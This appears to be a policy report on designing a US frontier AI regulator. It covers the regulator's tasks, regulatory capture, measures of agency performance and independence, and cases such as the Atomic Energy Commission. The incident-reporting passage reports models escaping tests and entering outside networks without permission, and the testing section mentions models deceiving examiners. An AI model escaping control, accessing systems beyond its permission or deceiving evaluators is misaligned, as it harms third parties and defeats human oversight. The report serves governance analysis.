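# Designing a Frontier AI Regulator: Structure, Expertise and Regulatory Capture

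## What a frontier AI regulator would do and what can go wrong with it

A frontier AI regulator is a public body with legal power over frontier developers, the companies that train AI models at or near the limit of current capability. It aims to prevent those models from causing serious harm, for example by helping someone attack a power grid or make a biological weapon, or by escaping their developer's control. As of December 2026, the United States has no such body. It has a small testing unit, an executive order, a voluntary pact and a White House task force, and Congress is considering several bills that would go further.

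Designing a frontier AI regulator involves many choices that are not specific to AI, such as where it sits in government, who leads it, who can dismiss its leaders, who funds it and whom it may hire. The United States has made these choices for regulators of railways, medicines, banks and nuclear plants since the 1880s, with mixed results. They affect both the regulator's expertise (the technical knowledge and judgement its staff can apply without relying on AI companies) and how easily those companies can make it serve their own interests.

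### The regulator's tasks

A regulator first has to know which models exist. The legal scholar Gillian Hadfield points out in *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance* (2026) that cars, pesticides, medical devices and securities offerings all go onto official American registers, but AI models do not. Under the scheme Hadfield favours, a developer would tell the government, in confidence, how much computing power and data went into a model, how large it is, what tests the developer ran and what dangers it knows of. The developer would not have to meet any standard. Commercial buyers would face penalties for using an unregistered model, so the government could halt a dangerous one by suspending its registration. Hadfield also expects the registry's staff to learn the technology from the filings, and so become the core of any larger agency needed later.

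The regulator next sets safety requirements, which cover the tests a developer must run, how it must guard a model against theft, and what results should stop a release. It then has to check the models or have somebody else check them. Checking cars is fairly simple. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration crashes cars with dummies inside into walls, measures the damage, publishes the data and sets national standards, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). Testing an AI model for danger means trying to make it do dangerous things, such as breaking into a computer network or deceiving its examiners, and there is no agreed way to do this.

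In *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy describe several problems with testing and certifying AI models. Models soon score so high on a benchmark that it no longer distinguishes safe models from dangerous ones. Test results lack realistic error margins, and a developer may change a model the day after it is certified. They recommend certifying a developer's processes and its continuous monitoring, and openly admitting that early evaluations deserve only provisional confidence. Two of the three once held senior AI posts at the National Security Agency (NSA) and the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), so this criticism of government testing comes partly from former insiders.

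Incident reports would cover failures that testing misses. Five senators wrote in a letter (Senator Mark Warner's office, *Warner, Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight*, 2026) that in July 2026 OpenAI models escaped from an internal test and broke into another company's network without any instruction to do so. By the end of September, Anthropic had reported four cases of its Claude models entering outside systems without permission, and Meta had also disclosed a testing incident (Mascellino, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, 2026). A legal duty to report would give companies less discretion over what they tell the public. It would also let one office compare incidents across companies, which no single developer can do.

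The regulator's two remaining tasks are inspection and correction. Inspectors with a right to enter a developer's premises, read its internal records and question its staff can find out whether it does what it told the regulator it does. If it does not, the regulator needs the power to order a repair, restrict a model or impose a fine, and a procedure for the company to contest the decision.

Nearly all of this work requires judgment. An official has to decide whether a worrying test result reflects a real danger or a badly built test, and whether a proposed fix is good enough. Few outsiders can second-guess these decisions, which makes expertise very valuable but also gives anyone who wants to influence the decisions plenty of opportunity.

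### What is unusual about the industry

Six companies signed the White House's safety accord in September 2026: Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia. A bank regulator can compare thousands of firms with one another, but an AI regulator would deal with only a handful. These companies are very rich, and each could argue that its systems are unlike anyone else's. A small staff could get to know every company well, but an official who fell out with one would lose good relations with a large part of the industry.

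The companies also hold most of the knowledge. Hadfield notes that frontier developers keep their training methods secret and that their models are too large for university or government laboratories to reproduce. Governments therefore know roughly what the companies have decided to tell them. By contrast, researchers can buy a car or a medical device, take it apart and study it using public science, and inventors who want a patent must disclose how their invention works. Nguyen and colleagues similarly complain that evaluators get access to models at a company's discretion, under a non-disclosure agreement, one release at a time. This gives evaluators a reason to stay on good terms with the company.

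Few people can test a frontier model well, and most of them work for developers, who pay more than the civil service can. The models also change from month to month, while a federal agency often needs a year or more to write a single rule.

The regulator must keep some findings classified, because a careful finding that a model can break into a certain kind of system is useful to anyone who wants to break in. Nguyen and colleagues observe that no examination of a stockbroker ever produced a national security asset, and that a body with early access to every leading model would become a prime target for spies. But secrecy also makes it harder to detect when a regulator has become too lenient, because the people who often notice this are journalists, academics and rival companies, who would not be able to read the classified findings.

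### Regulatory capture

Regulatory capture occurs when an industry, through its own efforts, steadily shifts regulation away from the public interest and towards its own. This definition is close to the one Daniel Carpenter and David Moss gave in *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2014), and it is narrower than everyday use. It excludes single lenient decisions, as well as leniency that comes from a president's own dislike of regulation, unless the industry worked to produce it.

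A concession to industry may be the right decision. The White House's draft of its June 2026 order on frontier models included a voluntary review period of up to ninety days before release. Companies argued that this would slow their products, and the final order shortened the period to thirty days, according to EDUCAUSE's *President Trump Signs Executive Order on AI Innovation and Cybersecurity*. The companies clearly influenced the order, but calling this capture would require showing that the longer period would have served the public better and that the change was part of a pattern.

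George Stigler's *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971) gave the classic account of regulatory capture. It argued that industries commonly seek regulation and shape it for their own benefit, whereas economists had often treated regulation as a burden the state imposes on industry for the public's sake. Companies have more reason to lobby than citizens do because each has more at stake. In a hypothetical example, a safety rule would cost five developers $1 billion in total and spare 300 million people harm worth $10 each. The public would gain $3 billion, but each developer would have $200 million at stake, enough to justify paying for lawyers, lobbyists and favourable research. Each citizen would have only $10 at stake, too little to justify spending an afternoon reading the draft rule. Citizens could pool their efforts, but each does better by leaving the work to others, while five companies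 can organise easily. Because the gains from weakening the rule are concentrated and the costs are dispersed, the regulator hears mostly from the developers.

Stigler was more interested in rules that keep competitors out, such as limits on entry to a trade, than in weak rules. Both kinds of capture are possible in AI. Developers might get the regulator to adopt tests so easy that none of them would fail. The largest developers might also welcome a demanding licence that they can afford and a newcomer cannot, which would look like strict regulation to outsiders.

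Stigler's theory has well-known trouble explaining some cases of deregulation. Congress freed airlines from most economic regulation in 1978 and trucking in 1980, although many of the protected firms fought to keep it. Concentrated interests sometimes lose, and more often when the public is paying attention. AI gets plenty of attention now, but attention tends to focus on the passing of a law, and a regulator makes most of its decisions in the years afterwards, when Stigler's theory applies more strongly.

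Industry influence reaches a regulator through four main channels:

- Money: companies fund campaigns and lobbyists, and sometimes the regulator's own budget.
- Jobs: officials who hope to work for a developer may hesitate to anger it, and those who came from one may still favour it.
- Information: a regulator that learns about a model only from its developer will tend to see the problem as the developer does.
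- Shared outlook: people with the same training and friends come to think alike, with no bribe or promise involved.

### Interference and incompetence

A regulator can fail the public even without industry influence. Elected officials or their staff may steer particular decisions for reasons unrelated to the regulator's legal purpose, such as rewarding a friendly company, punishing a critical one or avoiding bad news before an election. This is different from setting general policy, which most people think elected officials should do. A regulator can also fail because its staff lack competence. If they cannot tell dangerous models from harmless ones, they will approve some dangerous models and block some harmless ones, however honest and independent they are.

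Measures that fix one weakness in a regulator can worsen another. A law that protects the agency's head from dismissal stops a president from firing them for an honest finding, but also from removing one who has grown too close to the companies. Hiring from the developers is the quickest way to gain expertise, but it brings in people who have friends and habits from the industry and may later work there again. If Congress bars such hires, it closes one channel of capture but may leave the agency with nobody who understands the models. The staff would then have to rely on the companies for information, which gives the companies another way to influence them. Fees from developers can free the agency from having to seek money from Congress every year, but they make it depend on the firms it regulates.

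One failure can also lead to another. A company that cannot sway an agency's staff may lobby the White House to overrule them, which is both political interference and capture. So a designer has to judge which failure is most likely in this industry and under this constitution, and how much of the others to accept to guard against it.

### US oversight in December 2026

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a unit of the Commerce Department, is the nearest thing to a federal examiner of frontier models. It recently became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). "Super intelligence" is President Trump's preferred term for AI. The center's parent institute, NIST, made agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI for access to major new models before and after release. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*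 (2026) explains that those agreements left out other frontier developers and did not provide for public reporting of the tests. The center cannot compel anyone to submit a model.

The center also receives only $10 million a year, about an eighth of what its British counterpart gets, ABC News reported on 8 November. In April the administration hired a director and dismissed that person within days. The next director, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months (Stanciuc, 2026, *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months*), and the head of NIST has been acting director since. The center has stopped publishing its evaluations, and in August members of Congress began asking why. Two former officials, speaking anonymously, told the Associated Press that the administration had recently asked the center's staff to report informally to a White House office.

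Critics fear that the White House could alter or mute findings to suit the industry. Others think the closer tie might bring the center prominence and money. On the known facts, the center's silence could come from political pressure, deference to developers, a staff too small and unsettled to finish reports, or more than one of these. OpenAI has urged more funding for the center, which is some evidence against the idea that companies want a weak examiner, though a developer might prefer a friendly federal tester to a hostile one.

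Executive Order 14409, which Trump signed on 2 June 2026, added a second route for testing and gave the security agencies much of the responsibility for it. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), directs officials to develop a classified way of measuring models' ability to carry out cyberattacks. The director of the NSA decides which models count as "covered frontier models". Developers may then choose whether to give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. Under Section 3(c), the order cannot be read as authorizing mandatory licensing or approval before release. The Congressional Research Service warned of gaps if major developers don't take part, if officials define covered models narrowly or if the review is too short to find the risks.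 It also noted that the order provided no new funding.

The White House announced on 3 August that it had completed the voluntary framework, but it withheld the document, the testing measures and the starting date (Wang, 2026, *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*). The document was still secret on 10 September, when CBS News published *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

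Meanwhile the government had shown that it could stop a release without a licensing law. On 12 June, ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department told Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models, including foreign employees inside the United States. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality, so within hours it switched both models off for everyone. Some trusted partners regained access to Mythos 5 on 26 June, and the department lifted its export controls on 30 June, after eighteen days of private negotiation. Also on 26 June, OpenAI limited public access to its new GPT-5.6 after discussions with the administration.

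This chronology comes from the senators' letter in August. All five signatories are Democrats with an interest in making the administration look erratic, but the dates are specific, and the non-partisan Congressional Research Service also refers to the suspension. The department at first kept its reason secret. Officials later described it as a narrow "jailbreak", a way of getting round a model's safeguards. The senators accepted that the security concern may have been real, but asked what standard the government had applied, which law it had acted under, which officials had decided, and how a company could reply or appeal. A statute creating a regulator would normally settle these questions in advance. Capture is unlikely to explain the episode, because it deprived a leading developer of its newest products for days. But without a published reason, outsiders cannot tell whether the emergency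 decision was sound, clumsy or political.

In the autumn the administration returned to voluntary measures. Under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence of 29 September, as Mascellino summarises it, each company should have four layers of control: monitoring of its models during training and use, an internal team that checks that the monitoring works, an independent outside auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee that receives all their reports. These layers are a reasonable sketch of what a regulator might require, but the accord created no legal duty. The signatories agreed only that it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law. Trump called the accord "morally binding" and predicted that the companies would be "policing each other" (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026, *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*). By early November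 the administration had still not explained how it would monitor compliance.

On 4 October Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, a task force led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) lists the other leaders as the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon's chief technology officer and the head of the government's personnel office. They report to the president and the White House chief of staff. The group adopted its charter on 15 October, which started a 120-day period to work out how the government should handle AI, according to Gold (2026), in *White House's AI task force gets to work*. That period ends around 12 February 2027. The group also commissioned a study from the president's science advisers on cybersecurity, biological and other dual-use risks, and "model control and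 accountability".

Emil Michael of the Pentagon, a member of the Super Intelligence Force, is to build a system for developers to warn the government early about breaches, hacks and jailbreaks, and the force's leaders have told companies not to delay such warnings. The first meeting did not cover new laws or rules, according to a White House account cited by Stan (2026) in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*. Without a law requiring companies to report, the system would still depend on their cooperation, or on their fear of another order like the one in June.

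### The choices in a statute

Congress could give a regulator firmer ground, and the bills before it do so in quite different ways. Whoever drafts the final text will have to decide:

1. whether to place the regulator inside an existing department or let it stand alone;
2. whether a commission of several members or a single head should run it;
3. what can shield its leaders from political pressure, now that *Trump v. Slaughter* has ended most legal protection from dismissal;
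4. whether its money should come from fees on developers or from Congress;
5. how it can hire technical staff, and keep them, in competition with the companies;
6. which jobs its officials may take after they leave, and which former industry employees it may hire;
7. how much of the work to hand to private bodies, such as an industry-funded regulator on the model of the one for American stockbrokers, or auditors whom the developers pay;
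8. how to keep inspectors independent when they spend their working lives among the people they inspect.

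## How researchers measure agency performance and capture

Carrigan and Poole argue in *Structuring Regulators* (2015) that Congress can change how a regulator behaves and performs by changing its structure. It is harder to find out which structures work, because regulators have no profits to compare and companies that sway their decisions seldom do so openly. Researchers who study US agencies therefore rely on indirect evidence, mainly a White House scorecard, surveys of senior officials, a statistical coding of agencies' statutes, and case histories.

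### The White House scorecard

Under George W. Bush, the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) graded federal programmes from 2002 to 2008 using a questionnaire called the Program Assessment Rating Tool (PART). Norcross and Adamson report in *An Analysis of the Office of Management and Budget's Program Assessment Rating* that OMB had graded 973 programmes, accounting for 96% of federal spending, by the fiscal year 2008 budget. This coverage attracted researchers because they could compare very different parts of the government on one scale.

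Each assessment had 25 to 30 questions in four sections. Purpose and design counted for 20% of the total, strategic planning for 10%, management for 20% and results for 50%. OMB's *2006 PART Guidance* (2006) allowed two grades of partial success in the results section, but only yes or no answers in the others. OMB rated a programme "effective" if it scored at least 85 points out of 100, "moderately effective" from 70, "adequate" from 50, and "ineffective" below that. A programme without acceptable measures of its results was rated "results not demonstrated", whatever its total.

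The Commodity Futures Trading Commission, which regulates derivatives markets, scored 100 for purpose, 71 for planning, 100 for management and 67 for results. The weighted total is 20 + 7.1 + 20 + 33.5, or about 80.6 (OMB's own figure was 80.5). That score would normally earn "moderately effective", but the commission got zero on two questions about long-term outcome measures and so was rated "results not demonstrated". A frontier AI regulator could easily have the same trouble with outcome measures, since its successes would be attacks and accidents that never happened.

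OMB's examiners negotiated the answers with agency staff, and political appointees at OMB and the White House settled disputes, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Bush Administration's Program Assessment Rating Tool (PART)*. The president's team was therefore grading programmes that the president might want to cut. *Administrative Reform, Political Ideology, and Bureaucratic Effort* cites several studies in which liberal agencies and programmes fared worse. The graders may have been biased, or those programmes may really have been weaker, and we cannot tell which from the scores alone. Even a fair grader had to decide whether a target was "ambitious" or a design flaw "major". The Government Accountability Office, which audits agencies for Congress, found that OMB's staff did not interpret the questions consistently.

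Any bias in PART scores matters more for some comparisons than for others. David Lewis's *Testing Pendleton's Premise* found lower scores for programmes under politically appointed bureau chiefs than for those under career civil servants. If White House graders were lenient towards the president's own appointees, the true gap is wider than the measured one. But the scores would be a poor basis for comparing an environmental regulator with a weapons programme.

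Some programmes are also much easier to measure than others. On the results section, research programmes averaged 63 out of 100, regulatory programmes 51, and block grants 36. Block grants pass federal money to states and localities with few conditions, and Norcross and Adamson suggest that they produce little consistent data because local governments can spend the money so flexibly. A low score may therefore reflect a lack of good data rather than poor performance.

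Scores also rose quickly. Over five budgets, the share of programmes rated "effective" rose from 6% to 17%, while the share rated "results not demonstrated" fell from 50% to 21%. Programmes may have improved, OMB may have relaxed its grading, or agencies may have learned to give the answers the graders liked. Norcross and Adamson take the fact that very few ratings ever fell as some support for the last explanation.

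### Surveys of federal executives

Academic researchers have also surveyed senior officials, through the Survey on the Future of Government Service. These officials rate how well their own agency carries out its mission, from 1 to 5, and how skilled the workforces of other agencies are. Richardson, Clinton and Lewis (2017), in *Elite Perceptions of Agency Ideology and Workforce Skill*, used the 2014 answers to estimate workforce skill at 159 agencies. They used ratings from officials at other agencies because officials may not want to call their own colleagues unskilled. Their model adjusts for harsh and generous raters and gives more weight to people who have worked with the agency they are rating. The Federal Reserve and the National Institutes of Health ranked near the top, and the Transportation Security Administration near the bottom.

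These results match the agencies' reputations, which is reassuring, but the raters may be reporting reputation rather than skill. Richardson and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot conclusively show that the perceptions are accurate. The estimates also describe whole workforces, so an agency could rate highly for its economists and lawyers and still employ nobody who can test a frontier model.

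Response rates are low. Piper and Lewis (2022) report in *Codebook for Agency Performance Data* that about 24% of the executives took part in 2014 and 11% in 2020, during the pandemic. They weight the answers so that the respondents resemble the full group in location, rank and workplace, but weighting cannot correct for differences nobody recorded, such as a grudge against the agency's leaders. They leave out agencies with fewer than five respondents or fewer than thirty potential respondents, and warn that some skill estimates based on few raters jumped dramatically in 2020. A unit as small as the Commerce Department's AI testing center might not appear in such data.

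New agencies will be harder to compare with old ones. The government used to run a much larger annual survey of ordinary employees, but in July 2026 its personnel director told agencies to run their own (Kupor, 2026, *Annual Employee Survey Administration Requirements*). Agencies should include ten common questions, but they choose the timing and method. The director argued that agencies need more frequent results that they can act on, and that the old survey had come to be used for "vanity metrics" (FEDmanager, 2026, *OPM Ends FEVS, Highlights Strong Accountability in Quarterly Survey*). Critics replied that the old survey was valuable because it asked the same questions at every agency. The Partnership for Public Service, a non-profit group, ran a replacement in late 2025.

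### Measuring independence

In *What Makes an Agency Independent?* (2015), the political scientist Jennifer Selin recorded 50 structural features of 321 federal agencies and bureaus, mostly from their statutes, and used a statistical model to place each agency on two scales of independence. Selin found it too crude to divide agencies into independent commissions and everything else, as many studies do.

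The scale for independence of decision makers reflects limits on whom the president may appoint or dismiss. Multi-member boards, staggered terms and for-cause removal protection all raise an agency's score. The scale for independence of policy decisions reflects how far the agency can act without politicians reviewing its work. An agency scores higher here if it can bypass OMB, send its own lawyers to court or spend money outside the annual appropriations. Zero is the average on both scales, and one unit is a standard deviation. Selin's 2013 working paper gives these scores:

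| Agency | Independence of decision makers | Independence of policy decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Federal Reserve Board | 1.87 | 3.82 |
| Securities and Exchange Commission | 1.05 | 3.42 |
| NASA | 1.82 | −0.12 |
| Federal Aviation Administration | −0.79 | 2.08 |

NASA's statute restricts who may fill certain posts, but OMB, Congress and the secretary of defense can review what the agency does. By contrast, the head of the Federal Aviation Administration has no for-cause protection against removal, but OMB does not review the agency's budget or its communications with Congress.

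Selin checked the scales against a 2007–08 survey in which executives rated the White House's influence on their agency's policy from 0 to 4. Across 86 agencies, executives tended to report less White House influence when their agency's policy decisions scored as more independent. The model predicted a rating of about 3.7 for an agency built like the White House's drug policy office and 2.5 for one built like the Federal Reserve. The independence of an agency's decision makers made no detectable difference to the ratings.

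The survey cannot distinguish an agency that the president leaves alone from one that already does what the president wants. Selin suggests that staff may see no interference because a president who has put loyal people in charge has no need to interfere. The finding is therefore less reassuring than it might seem for a drafter who can no longer count on for-cause protection.

The scores are also based on the law as it stood in 2013, so they count dismissal protection that *Trump v. Slaughter* has since mostly ended. *The independence of regulatory authorities* found that, among European regulators, legal independence does not always bring independence in practice, and that some regulators are independent in practice without being legally independent.

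### Proving capture

None of these instruments measures capture. A regulator could have skilled staff, tidy management and strong legal independence, and still favour the industry in every close decision. Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, hold that anyone who alleges capture ought to show three things:

1. what the public interest required, in terms specific enough that evidence or argument could prove them wrong;
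2. that policy shifted away from the public interest and towards the industry's;
3. that the industry intended this shift and acted to bring it about, effectively enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of it.

Many accusations of capture show only that a company gained from a decision or had a motive to seek it. Almost every rule benefits someone, so a researcher who looks for winners will almost always find some.

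Scholars have long quoted a famous 1892 letter as evidence of capture. In it, Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer who soon became attorney general, advised a railway president not to seek repeal of the law that created the Interstate Commerce Commission, because the commission would come to adopt the railways' point of view. Carpenter and Moss point out that the letter contains only a prediction, by a man with a stake in the matter, and no evidence of what the commission later did.

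Closer study has weakened the evidence for capture in other well-known cases. In 1927 the Federal Radio Commission refused to widen the broadcast band, and later writers blamed established stations that wanted to keep out competitors. Moss and Carpenter, in *Conclusion*, the closing chapter of the same book, report that historical research found essentially no evidence of this. Listeners and radio manufacturers had wanted the same decision. The Minerals Management Service, which oversaw offshore drilling, became a standard example of capture after the Deepwater Horizon oil spill in 2010. Industry did influence it, but voters and legislators had also pushed it in a pro-industry direction and given it aims that may have been incompatible. Carpenter and Moss find that the Civil Aeronautics Board, which controlled entry to the airline business until deregulation, comes closest among American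 cases to meeting their standard. Even there, they consider the proof of industry intent and action incomplete.

Carpenter and Moss concede that such a demanding standard will miss some real capture, but they think false accusations are the more common error. The intent requirement is especially hard to apply to capture through a shared outlook. Officials who slowly adopt the industry's view count as captured only if companies set out to produce that result, and companies rarely write such plans down.

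The public interest is also hard to define. Engstrom (2013) observes that every claim of capture depends on a difficult judgment about what would have happened without it. Carpenter has suggested in ProMarket that researchers could use the purposes Congress wrote into the statute as a benchmark. This gives the drafter of an AI bill a practical reason to be specific. Almost any decision would be consistent with a duty to "promote safe innovation", whereas a duty to stop the release of models that fail a defined test would let outsiders see when the regulator had departed from its mandate. The benchmark doesn't help, however, if the industry shaped the statute itself.

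Capture also comes in degrees. Moss and Carpenter start with a regulation's benefits, B, and subtract its costs, K, and the loss that capture causes, C. In the simplest version, capture is weak if B − K − C is positive and strong if it is negative. Suppose a testing rule would prevent $10 billion of harm and cost $4 billion. If lobbying removes $2 billion of the benefit, the public still gains $4 billion, and the sensible response is to repair the rule. If lobbying removes $7 billion, the public loses $1 billion and would be better off with no rule or with a new regulator. Capture can therefore be weak even when industry influences nearly every decision an agency makes, as long as the remaining protection is worth more than it costs.

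Moss and Carpenter suspect that strong capture is rare, and their case studies give some support. But few allegations could meet their standard of proof, so they would have found few proven cases even if capture were common and well hidden.

### Why simple comparisons mislead

Even perfect scores would not reveal which structure works best, because Congress does not hand out structures at random. Suppose that independence adds five points to any agency's score, but that Congress grants it mostly to agencies with hard jobs. With 20 imaginary agencies, the scores might look like this:

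| | Independent | Not independent |
|---|---|---|
| Hard job | 8 agencies, 55 points each | 2 agencies, 50 points each |
| Easy job | 2 agencies, 75 points each | 8 agencies, 70 points each |
| Average | 59 | 66 |

A researcher who compared only the averages would conclude that independence lowers an agency's score by seven points, when it actually raises the score by five. Comparing agencies with equally hard jobs would solve the problem, but researchers can seldom look up how hard an agency's job is. If Congress instead tended to give independence to agencies with easy jobs, comparing averages would make independence look better than it is.

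Researchers can avoid this problem when something unrelated to difficulty decides who gets which treatment. For example, some cooling-off rules apply only to officials paid above a certain salary. Officials just above and just below that threshold do much the same work, so if they behave differently, the rule is the likely cause. The comparison fails if officials hold down their pay to stay below the threshold, although that would show how much they value a future job in industry.

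When inspectors rotate among companies on a fixed timetable, researchers can also compare how the same company fares under different inspectors. The timetable has to be fixed because a manager who sends the toughest inspectors to the worst companies reintroduces the selection problem. Random assignment is better still, because the factories assigned to each auditor will on average be alike in everything else, including things nobody thought to measure.

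These designs suit rules about inspectors, auditors and former officials, where there are hundreds or thousands of cases to compare. Researchers can't randomly assign agencies to be led by a commission or a single head, and there are few federal regulators to compare. The evidence on how to manage a regulator's people therefore tends to be stronger than the evidence on its overall structure.

### Applying the findings to frontier AI

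A sound finding about banks or factories may not hold for frontier AI. Before relying on such a finding, a drafter should ask how many firms the regulator in the study oversaw, how much more the industry paid its staff than the government did, and whether outsiders could see the regulator's mistakes.

If Stigler was right that small groups organise more easily than large ones, a study of an industry with many small firms may understate the risk of capture in frontier AI, which has few developers. Some remedies also work less well when there are few firms. For example, rotating inspectors is meant to stop them growing close to any one firm, but an inspector who rotates among six developers soon returns to the first.

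The larger the pay gap between government and industry, the more an official stands to gain from pleasing a future employer. If a study found that examiners do not go easy on companies that would pay them 20% more, that would be weak evidence that officials would show the same restraint toward a developer that might pay them five times as much. A large gap also means that officials give up more income during a cooling-off period, which could deter good candidates from government work.

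The economist Clare Leaver has proposed that officials who worry about their careers distort their decisions to avoid public criticism, which the Cicero Institute's *Squawking & Capture* calls the "minimal squawk" hypothesis. The direction of the distortion depends on which errors people notice. If a drug regulator approves a harmful medicine, the victims may be easy to identify, while patients who died waiting for a good one are not, so caution is safer for the official's career. Frontier AI regulators may face the opposite incentive. A developer will complain the same day if the regulator blocks its model, but a dangerous model might do no visible harm for months, and the test result that should have stopped it may be classified.

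## Inside an existing department or standing alone

Congress could put a frontier AI regulator inside a cabinet department such as Commerce or Energy, attach it to an existing agency such as the Securities and Exchange Commission, or create a new agency outside any department. The choice affects who sets the regulator's priorities, how soon it can start work, and what else the officials above it want from the companies it regulates.

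### What a parent department controls

A regulator inside a department answers to a secretary whose main job is usually something else, such as promoting exports or maintaining nuclear weapons, and who sets priorities to match. The regulator's budget request competes with those of its sister bureaus before it reaches the White House. The department's lawyers review its draft rules and can delay them. Statutes often give legal powers to the secretary, who delegates them to a bureau and may later withdraw them.

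An existing department supplies a new regulator with lawyers, computers, a personnel office and sometimes useful legal powers. It may also have security clearances and rooms approved for classified work, which staff need if they test models for skill at cyberattacks or weapons design. The *AI Governance Authority Options Memo* (2023), from the Special Competitive Studies Project, a Washington think tank, rates a stand-alone agency as the slowest and most expensive option because it would start without these resources. In favor of such an agency, the memo argues that it would build up expertise and institutional memory, and that its task could not be neglected for a department's older duties. The memo also considers a White House office, which could coordinate other agencies but could not regulate companies itself.

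A standalone agency does not answer to a department secretary, but the president still has power over it. Since February 2025, an executive order has required most independent agencies to submit their important rules for White House review, as departments do, and *Trump v. Slaughter* lets the president dismiss most of their leaders. *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI* (Thomas, 2026) therefore argues that formal independence is no longer a reason to prefer one agency to another. A regulator's attitude will follow the party in power wherever Congress puts it, so the choice should depend on expertise and fit.

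That probably goes too far, because an agency's purpose can outlast its leaders. Carrigan and Poole recount that after President Reagan appointed a pro-industry general counsel to the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission in 1981, the commission's lawsuits fell almost at once, then rose just as abruptly when the appointee left. A regulator whose parent department exists to help industry might not recover like this.

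Congress can also place a regulator inside an existing institution but limit that institution's control over it. The Federal Aviation Administration is part of the Transportation Department, but the law gives its administrator, not the transportation secretary, the final say over matters such as staffing and purchasing. The Dodd–Frank Act of 2010 put the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau inside the Federal Reserve but gave it its own director, whom the president appoints.

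### Evidence on competing missions

*Structured to Fail?* (Carrigan 2012), a Harvard dissertation that became a book in 2017, tested the common belief that agencies regulate badly when they also have other work. Carrigan matched 1,062 federal programmes to 144 agencies and averaged each agency's results scores from PART, the Bush-era scorecard, giving more weight to better-funded programmes. A separate survey of federal employees in 2006 and 2008 measured how many strongly agreed that they knew how their work related to their agency's goals.

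| Type of agency | Number | Average results score (out of 100) | Staff who strongly agreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regulates only | 11 | 63.3 | 31.9% |
| Does not regulate | 95 | 56.2 | 32.3% |
| Regulates and does other work | 38 | 47.9 | 29.1% |

Because there were only 11 pure regulators, Carrigan grouped them with the agencies that do not regulate for the main test. The mixed agencies scored 9 points lower than this combined group. A gap that large would arise by chance less than 2% of the time if the groups were alike. The gap was about 9.5 points after Carrigan adjusted for funding and for either the agency's political leaning or its parent department.

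In Carrigan's scores, agencies that combine regulation with other work did about equally badly on their regulatory programmes (49.0) and their other programmes (48.2). This doesn't support the usual view that such agencies neglect regulation in favour of something more popular. If the pattern holds for AI, a department that took on frontier regulation might do its existing work worse too.

One likely cause is confusion about priorities. Carrigan and Poole give the example of the old Immigration and Naturalization Service, which had to find and remove illegal immigrants while also helping farms bring in foreign workers, and whose staff had low morale. The survey is consistent with this, though a difference of three percentage points is small. A later study, *Unpacking the Effects of Competing Mandates on Agency Performance* (2018), found that agencies with more programmes performed worse,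 largely because they more often had to take conflicting stances towards the same people or firms. This kind of conflict is the concern in AI, where a department might court a developer as a partner and also have to order it to withhold a model.

Staff also tend to favour goals they can measure. Commerce can count the sales it helps companies make, but it could not count the attacks a cautious testing office prevented.

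Splitting a mixed agency would not necessarily raise its score by 9.5 points because, as with independence, Congress does not combine missions at random. Carrigan suggests that legislators sometimes combine tasks because the tasks need close coordination, and that such tasks may be hard under any structure. If so, two separate agencies would face the same hard tasks and would also have to coordinate with each other.

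### The Atomic Energy Commission

The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which Congress established in 1946, is the classic American case of an agency that promoted and regulated the same technology. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 opened the way to commercial nuclear power and gave the AEC both jobs. According to *History*, published by its successor, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the AEC tried to protect the public without imposing requirements that would hold back the industry's growth.

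The commission saw the difficulty early and tried to solve it internally. In 1961 it divided the two functions between a general manager and a director of regulation, and in 1963 it moved them to different locations. A growing number of critics still charged that its rules on radiation, reactor safety, plant siting and the environment were too weak. In 1971 a federal appeals court ruled in the *Calvert Cliffs* case that the commission's procedures did not comply with a new environmental law. By 1973 the commission itself was asking for a legal separation, which both supporters and opponents of nuclear power wanted.

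President Ford signed the Energy Reorganization Act on 11 October 1974. The five-member Nuclear Regulatory Commission took over regulation, and the Energy Research and Development Administration, under a single administrator, took over development. Both opened on 19 January 1975. *Atomic Fission* (Wellock and Boyle, 2025), an official history, follows both agencies into the early 1980s. The development agency became part of the new Energy Department in 1977, and both that department and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission survived attempts to dismantle them.

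The new regulator took over the old commission's regulatory work and many of its people. The presidential commission that investigated the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island power plant found that some of the old promotional philosophy still influenced the regulator. Ending an agency's legal duty to promote an industry is easier than ending its staff's sympathy for that industry.

The history of the Atomic Energy Commission is better evidence about trust than about safety. Separating regulation from promotion within the commission failed to convince the public that it judged reactors honestly, and by 1974 even the nuclear industry's supporters had given up on the arrangement. Whether splitting the commission made reactors safer is harder to say, because we can't know what would have happened without the split.

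### The Minerals Management Service

The Minerals Management Service (MMS), which oversaw offshore drilling, started as a reform. Its predecessor in the Interior Department, the US Geological Survey, was so bad at collecting oil and gas royalties that Congress's auditors had criticised it repeatedly since the late 1950s. The Survey also shared offshore work with the Bureau of Land Management, and they duplicated some tasks and overlooked others. After an independent commission investigated, Interior Secretary James Watt created MMS in 1982 with two main divisions, one to collect revenue and one to lease tracts of seabed to oil companies and regulate what they did there.

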